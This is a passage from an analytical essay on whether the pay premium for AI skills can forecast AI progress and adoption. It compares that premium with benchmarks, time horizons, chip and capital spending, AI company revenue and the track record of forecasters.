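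This probably applies to AI builders too, although the model concerns occupations rather than AI skills. An engineer who adapts existing AI models for a retailer has many close competitors, including ordinary programmers with good AI tools, while a researcher who designs new training methods has very few. The engineer's pay could therefore fall while the researcher's rises, leaving the average premium for builders unchanged.

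The competition may also take years to arrive. In a version of the model where retraining takes time, about 80 percent of the effect of lower barriers appears within nine years. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that the ratings are hard to check, and the model leaves out new tasks and the speed of adoption. However, they cite some support from wage data. Klein Teeselink and Carey's study of job postings in 39 countries found that automation raised advertised wages when it left the more expert tasks to people, but not when it left the easier ones.

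### When AI does the AI work

Forecasting is hardest when AI systems take over the work of building AI. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) draws on a securities filing in which Anthropic also said that its engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23 percent in March.

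Partial automation could raise builders' pay. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI does 90 of them. Each remaining human hour supports ten times as much research, and if the project can't be done without those hours, a lab may pay far more for them. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, the exact productivity gain is −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of time saved. With σ at 2, ε at 1 and no new competitors, saving 26 percent of builders' time would raise their pay by about 10 log points, and saving 90 percent would raise it by about 77. But the share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure time saved, because engineers use part of the saved time to check the code.

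The gain would disappear if AI could do the last ten hours as well. An employer won't pay a person much more for a task than the AI would cost. If an agent reliably completes a four-hour task for $40, a person can earn at most about $10 an hour for doing it. The premium could therefore rise for years and then fall suddenly, just as AI research becomes fully automated.

The premium could also fall earlier. Labs might want only a little more research as it becomes cheaper, for example because they lack the chips to run more experiments. With σ at 0.5, which is lower than Hosseini and Lichtinger allow, saving 26 percent of builders' time would reduce their pay by about 10 log points instead of raising it. Pay could also fall because directing AI agents requires less specialized training than writing the code did, so more workers could do the job.

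In either case, the labor market data would look like a collapse in demand, with pay, postings and eventually the number of AI builders all falling. A forecaster who used the premium to predict capability would expect progress to slow, at the time when a correct forecast mattered most. Progress could instead be accelerating, because AI systems would be doing research faster and more cheaply than the people they replaced.

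There is little sign of this yet at the labs. Anthropic's workforce has kept growing quickly, and its agents may be making those employees more valuable for now. The effect probably differs between specialties. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. People who monitor training runs therefore have more reason to worry than people who write serving code, and a builder premium that averages the two jobs could hide the change.

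### Reasons to expect a rise

The adjusted American premium and the posting share were both at their highest at the end of 2025, according to Castaneda and colleagues, which is the strongest evidence that AI skills are not yet ordinary. Demand has continued to spread since then, at least in Britain. The Decoder's *UK's job market is splitting in two as AI demand surges* reports that 9.4 percent of British postings on Indeed mentioned AI in late June 2026, up from about 2 percent in 2023. Hiring fell in many kinds of knowledge work over the same period, so part of the increase reflects fewer postings for other jobs. Weak demand for other workers can also raise the premium.

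Employers also say they intend to pay more. *Despite fears AI will kill jobs* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that the recruitment company Robert Half found that about 72 percent of managers planned to raise pay for new hires with relevant AI skills. That is hard to reconcile with Payscale's survey a year earlier, in which most employers offered nothing extra. Managers may have changed their minds, but they may also not follow through, and Robert Half's pay projections are modest. It expects starting pay to rise by 3.3 percent for data scientists, less than the 3.9 percent it expects for executive assistants. Across all the jobs it covers, it expects a rise of 1.7 percent, so data scientists' starting pay would rise by less than 2 percent relative to the average in a year.

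New skills are a better reason to expect the average premium to hold up. According to Stanford's AI Index, as cited by KDnuggets, the share of AI job postings that mention agentic AI (systems that carry out sequences of actions on their own) rose from 0.69 to 18.9 percent in one year. Few workers can have much experience with skills that employers so rarely mentioned a year earlier. These new skills can keep the average premium up while older AI skills lose theirs.

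## How does the premium compare with benchmarks and investment figures?

Forecasters would have to weigh even a well-measured premium against figures they already use, such as AI models' test scores, the computing power of new chips, technology companies' spending and AI companies' revenue.

| Indicator | What it measures | How often and how late it appears | How it is revised | When it stops being informative | Capability or diffusion |
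|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | Extra advertised pay for AI skills | Could be monthly, within weeks; research estimates come months or years late | The vendor relabels old postings, and the skill list grows | When the mix of jobs changes, or employers stop listing the skill | Diffusion |
| Posting share | Share of postings that ask for an AI skill | Same as the premium | Same as the premium | When employers take the skill for granted | Diffusion |
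| Benchmark score | Share of a fixed set of problems that a model solves | With each new model, often the same day | Testers fix faulty problems or rerun models | Near 0 and near 100 percent | Capability |
| Time horizon | Length of the tasks a model can complete at a set success rate | Often within weeks of a new model | Testers change the set of tasks | When too few of the tasks are long enough | Capability |
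| Capability index | A model's general ability, estimated from many benchmarks | As benchmark results arrive | New results can shift old estimates | When models have mastered all its benchmarks | Capability |
| Chip computing power | Capacity of newly sold AI chips | Quarterly, some months late | Estimates change as companies report sales | When chips sit idle | Both |
| Capital spending | What technology companies spend on buildings and equipment | Quarterly, with plans up to a year ahead | Companies often change their plans | When rivalry or easy credit drives the spending | Both |
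| AI company revenue | What customers pay for AI | Quarterly for listed companies, irregularly for others | Accounting methods differ and change | When customers switch supplier or a few buyers dominate | Diffusion |

Only three of the eight indicators relate mainly to diffusion, and two of those come from job advertisements. There are therefore fewer alternatives to the premium for judging diffusion than for judging capability.

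### Why benchmark scores stop being useful

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so their scores no longer show which is better. FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, is a recent example. The best score on its hardest part, Tier 4, was about 5 percent at its launch in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13 percent for GPT-5 Pro, which solved six of the 48 problems, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, 14 months after the launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6 percent for the new model, which made Tier 4 nearly useless for comparing the best models.

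A standard model of test scores explains why this can happen so fast:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(C − D))

- C is the model's ability.
- D is the difficulty of the test, on the same scale.

If each model in a series is three units more capable than the last, and the first is six units below the difficulty of the test, their scores are 0.2, 5, 50, 95 and 99.8 percent. The four improvements in capability are equally large, but the middle two add about 45 points each and the other two only about 5 each. A forecaster who looks at raw scores will therefore see little progress, then sudden large gains, then little progress again.

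OpenAI's access to some FrontierMath problems doesn't seem to have helped its models. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, along with their solutions. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those 28 problems and 55 percent of the 20 that Epoch had kept back.

### Measures built to last longer

One way to avoid a ceiling is to measure the length of tasks instead of the share a model solves. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, records how long human experts take to complete various software tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate:

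p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

- p is the chance that the model completes the task.
- t is how long the task takes a human expert.
- h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.
- b determines how fast success declines as tasks get longer.

With an h of 12 hours and a b of 1, a model completes a three-hour task 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 80 percent of the time, so three hours is its 80 percent time horizon. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 1.5 hours as the longest 80 percent horizon on April 20, 2026. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

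A time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but measuring longer ones means designing longer tasks and paying experts to do them. If only five tasks in the set take a month, one extra success raises the success rate at that length by 20 percentage points. The estimates are therefore likely to become less precise as models improve.

The Epoch Capabilities Index instead combines many benchmarks. It uses the same kind of curve as the test-score model above, with an extra term for how sharply scores rise on each benchmark, and estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together. If a model scores 95 percent on an old test and 50 percent on a new one, the new test must be three units harder. If a later model scores 95 percent on the new test, its ability is three units higher than the first model's, although it would have gained less than 5 points on the old test. The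 index can continue as long as someone keeps adding harder benchmarks.

A single number for ability can hide large differences between tasks, though. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on a technology company's blog, the tables that show the model's near-perfect scores also rank it fourth on one general index and last on another difficult exam. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of cybersecurity skills, falls from 100 to 39 percent when the test leaves out historical vulnerabilities, which a model could have learned about in training.

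Forecasters can also name specific tasks in advance. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten such predictions, two each for game play, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. In each category, the writer had given AI about an 80 percent chance of doing the easier task by the end of the year and a 20 percent chance of doing the harder one. Choosing tasks this way avoids saturation but makes the results harder to compare from year to year.

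### Why a high score doesn't establish use

A benchmark problem comes with everything the model needs and an answer that a computer can check. An accounting firm has to find the right files, give the model access to them, check its work and take responsibility for mistakes. If a tax return involves ten steps and a model gets each one right 98 percent of the time, it completes the whole return correctly only 82 percent of the time (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82). The firm can't tell in advance which returns are wrong, so someone has to check all of them.

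AI use trails far behind benchmark scores. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI assisted with 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, when the best models solved about 40 percent of FrontierMath. Roughly a quarter of American businesses used AI in October 2026, a month after models saturated FrontierMath Tier 4.

High benchmark scores still matter for diffusion, because firms can't adopt a capability that doesn't exist. Benchmarks give forecasters an idea of what firms could do with AI, but not of when they will do it.

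### Chips and capital spending

A company that buys thousands of AI chips expects to have profitable work for them. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing power at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

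These are estimates, because chipmakers seldom publish exact sales. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) explains that Epoch derives them from financial reports and analysts' figures. Epoch converts different chips into a common unit, the computing power of Nvidia's H100. By January 2026, the world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents.

Forecasters can learn more from new purchases than from the total. If purchases have been growing 2.5-fold a year and then level off, the total still increases by about 80 percent over the next year, because each quarter's purchases are large compared with everything bought before. Someone who watched only the total could take a year or more to notice that buyers had lost confidence.

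Spending plans appear even earlier. For 2026, Amazon plans capital spending of about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together that is up to $740 billion, about 80 percent more than the roughly $410 billion they spent in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found in June 2026 that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow or use savings, so the spending shows considerable confidence in future demand.

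But the confidence could be misplaced. A company may also build because it fears losing customers to a rival, even if it doubts there will be enough demand for both. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that some forecasters attributed the construction boom and high valuations to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to increase revenue enormously.

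The dollar figures are also imperfect because they include spending on warehouses, offices and other things unrelated to AI, and they rise with chip prices even if the number of chips stays the same. Adding up announcements from different companies can also count the same computing capacity twice. If a cloud company spends $10 billion on a data center and an AI lab agrees to rent it for $12 billion, the announcements total $22 billion for one data center.

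Capital spending should still be a better guide than the premium to how much computing will be available next year, because it reflects decisions companies have already made and involves far larger sums than the salaries in job advertisements. It is less closely tied to AI use in ordinary firms. The spending figures don't separate chips that train new models, which add to capability, from chips that run services such as a law firm's chatbot, which support diffusion.

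### OpenAI's two revenue figures

Revenue should be a more direct measure of diffusion, since customers pay for AI that they at least intend to use. But reported revenue can change even when customers' payments don't. In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. In October, The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) put it $20 billion lower, although what customers paid had not changed.

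Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the difference came from accounting. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and count the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure was OpenAI's revenue calculated by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the companies directly. Both methods comply with American accounting rules.

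A forecaster who mixed the two methods could make several mistakes:

- Recording $70 billion in September and $50 billion in November would suggest a 29 percent collapse.
- Anthropic's annualized revenue was around $65 billion in September, according to Todd, so OpenAI was ahead by one method and behind by the other.
- If a cloud provider keeps $30 of each $100, a customer who moves $100 of spending from OpenAI to Anthropic raises the two companies' combined revenue by $30 without spending any more on AI.

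Annualizing adds another distortion because it projects recent sales over a full year. If a company's monthly revenue climbs steadily from $2 billion in January to $4 billion in December, its annualized revenue in December is $48 billion, but it took in only about $36 billion that year. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes OpenAI's annualized figure, which combines income from active subscriptions with a yearly projection based on recent usage.

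Even a consistent revenue series can mislead. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew 50 percent between the second and third quarters, but at the end of November it was still about $50 billion, 20 percent below what the company had hoped for. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) connects the slowdown with the company's latest model. One company's stagnation is weak evidence that customers as a whole have stopped buying more AI, because some may have moved to Anthropic or Google, and it is even weaker evidence about capability.

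Revenue has another weakness as a measure of diffusion. In Ramp's payment data, the top 1 percent of firms account for 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses, so revenue could double without any new firm adopting AI.

### How forecasts have fared

Forecasters with access to all these figures have mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress that AI made on four benchmarks, while experts gave it 24.6 percent. One of the four was a gold medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters thought 2.3 percent likely.

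*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey the institute now runs, which asks 339 experts for forecasts every month and also includes superforecasters and members of the public. In October 2026, Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, reviewed many of its forecasts and his own. The table combines these forecasts with results from the institute and from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

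| Forecaster | Question | Median or personal forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in Epoch's survey | FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Participants in Epoch's survey | Cybench (cybersecurity) score, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Experts on the panel | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Todd | FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
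| Experts on the panel | 80 percent time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 |
| Most forecasters | Work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Todd | Revenue of frontier AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Possibly too high |

Todd gives two reasons for his early forecasting errors. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated every point on a benchmark as equal. He now considers a rise from 2 to 4 percent as large an advance as one from 10 to 20 percent, which fits the S-shaped curve of test scores. He corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025, and his forecasts then became more accurate.

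Some experts may still be making the first mistake. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the panel expected the 80 percent time horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it to do so by 2028. But Todd predicts that it will reach six hours by the end of 2026. If that is right, the horizon is doubling about every eight months and will reach eight hours in the spring of 2027.

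In mathematics, Todd put too little weight on benchmarks. He expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries, and gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a problem as famous as a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. The median estimate for when AI would do this, among more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024, was about 2054. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026.

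Extrapolation is harder to beat than these stories suggest. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to outperform two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that the rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

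Forecasters do not always underestimate technology. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The five AI forecasts in the table that were clearly too low were also wrong for the same reason, the acceleration after 2024, so they are much weaker evidence of a general bias than they seem. A forecaster who doubled every AI prediction to correct for these errors could easily overshoot if progress slowed.

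Surveys about more distant events are harder to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2061 in an earlier survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. The paper leaves open whether researchers were responding to progress or following an old habit of placing such systems 15 to 25 years away.

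None of these forecasts or surveys uses pay for AI skills, though other forecasters may. The panel has come fairly close with two questions. In late 2025 it asked what share of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies would have a year of experience or less, and the median expert expected the share to stay near 7 percent through 2040. It also asked how much leading AI companies would be worth per employee.

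New inputs would probably be most valuable for questions about the economy. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that well-known AI forecasters did well on capability by taking long-run trends seriously, but did worse on politics, culture and the economy, which increasingly determine what happens with AI. Diffusion is an economic question, so if the premium had any predictive value, it would be for questions of this kind.

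### How far the premium should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 percent chance that more than 30 percent of American businesses will use AI a year from now. The premium then rises. How much the forecast should change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing this signal if adoption will pass the threshold, divided by the chance of seeing it if adoption won't. The rule is:

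new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 40 percent chance means odds of 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. If the premium rises in 55 percent of cases where adoption passes the threshold and in 50 percent of cases where it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.1. The new odds are 0.73, a probability of 42 percent. If the rates are 75 percent and still 50 percent, the ratio is 1.5, the new odds are 1, and the probability is 50 percent.

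The forecaster should also lower the forecast when the premium doesn't rise, because someone who reacts only to increases will gradually become too confident. With the weak signal, the ratio when the premium doesn't rise is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9, which reduces the probability to 37.5 percent.

There is no good evidence yet that the ratio for the premium is even as high as 1.1. It could be below 1, because expensive specialists may slow adoption. Until someone measures the ratio, a forecaster who already knows current adoption and firms' stated plans should leave the 40 percent almost unchanged.

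### Signals with the same cause

The premium, the posting share and capital spending may all rise together. A forecaster can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the signals are independent given whether adoption will pass the threshold. Signals with a common cause repeat much of the same information, so multiplying their ratios would count it more than once. For example, if each of the three had a ratio of 1.5, multiplying would give 3.4 and raise the forecast from 40 to 69 percent, which would be too high if they shared a cause.

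In a hypothetical example, a technology boom is under way in 60 percent of cases where adoption passes the threshold and 40 percent of cases where it doesn't. Each of the three signals rises 90 percent of the time in a boom and 10 percent of the time otherwise. The boom is the signals' only connection with one another and with adoption.

- One signal has a likelihood ratio of (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.58 / 0.42 = 1.38. It raises the forecast to 48 percent.
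- Treating three rising signals as independent gives 1.38³ = 2.6 and a forecast of 64 percent.
- The correct ratio for all three is (0.6 × 0.9³ + 0.4 × 0.1³) / (0.4 × 0.9³ + 0.6 × 0.1³) = 1.50, and the correct forecast is 50 percent.

The second and third signals together add only 2 percentage points. Even a hundred such signals couldn't push the forecast above 50 percent, because they only help the forecaster determine whether there is a boom. Being certain of a boom would give a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5.

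The release of ChatGPT was a common cause of changes in pay, hiring and adoption. The premium and the posting share can also move together because both are calculated from the same job advertisements. If Lightcast adds a popular skill to its list, both can change at once even if the labor market hasn't changed.

For the same reason, a forecaster who already knows the posting share, the spending plans and past adoption needs to know how much a rise in the premium adds to that information, not the premium's likelihood ratio on its own. In this example, the rise adds almost nothing.

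### A premium series worth using

The published estimates weren't designed for forecasting, but researchers could use the same job postings to build a series that is. They would need to fix the list of skills when the series begins and track each later year's new skills separately, so that the arrival of agentic AI doesn't look like higher pay for machine learning. They would also need separate series for builder and user skills, because the premiums for the two differ in size and may move in opposite directions.

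A fixed mix of jobs matters just as much. Statistical agencies solve a similar problem when they track the price of a fixed basket of goods. For AI skills, the calculation would be:

P(t) = Σ w(j) × p(j, t)

- P(t) is the premium in month t.
- p(j, t) is the premium within one narrow group of jobs, j, such as accountants in Chicago banks, compared with similar jobs that don't ask for the skill.
- w(j) is that group's share of AI postings in a base year, which stays the same from month to month.

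Suppose the premium is 9 log points in software jobs and 2 in office jobs. If software's share of AI postings falls from 80 to 50 percent, the ordinary average drops from 7.6 to 5.5 log points. The fixed-mix premium stays at 7.6, because no employer has changed its offer. The weights would slowly go out of date as new kinds of jobs appeared, so researchers should update them about once a year and link the old and new series using a month that both cover.

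Very narrow groups contain few postings, which makes the estimates noisy. Castaneda and colleagues' sample of ten million postings has a quarterly error of up to about 2 log points. Ten times as many postings, which Lightcast has, would cut that to about 0.6 log points (2 / √10). Following only employers that stated pay throughout would also help.

Each release should report the wage premium alongside at least the posting share for the same skills and jobs. An estimate of how many workers have the skills, perhaps from online résumés, would be better, because a premium that falls while the number of qualified workers grows means something very different from one that falls while that number shrinks.

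Researchers should also save every release exactly as they first published it. Lightcast relabels old postings, so without these saved copies, a test on past data would give the forecaster information that nobody had at the time.

Such a series would be worth using in forecasts only if it improved them out of sample, meaning on events not used to build the forecasting method. To test this, the researcher would make two sets of forecasts, identical except that one used the premium, and compare their Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A 40 percent forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't. The researcher should also compare both sets with the simple rules of no change and a continued trend, since those rules beat individual forecasters in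 the 2022 tournament.

The likelihood ratios from the earlier example show how large the test would have to be. A forecaster who always says 40 percent, for events that happen 40 percent of the time, has an average Brier score of 0.24. The stronger signal, with a ratio of 1.5, lowers the score to 0.225. Distinguishing an improvement of that size from luck takes roughly 230 independent forecasts. The weaker signal, with a ratio of 1.1, lowers the score only to 0.2394, and detecting that improvement would take more than 6,000 forecasts.

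National adoption figures can't supply so many cases, but data on individual firms, such as Kharazian's payment records, might. Forecasts for firms in the same industry and year aren't independent, so the effective number of cases would be much smaller than the 21,000 firms in those records. That could still be enough to detect the stronger signal, if the premium turns out to be one.
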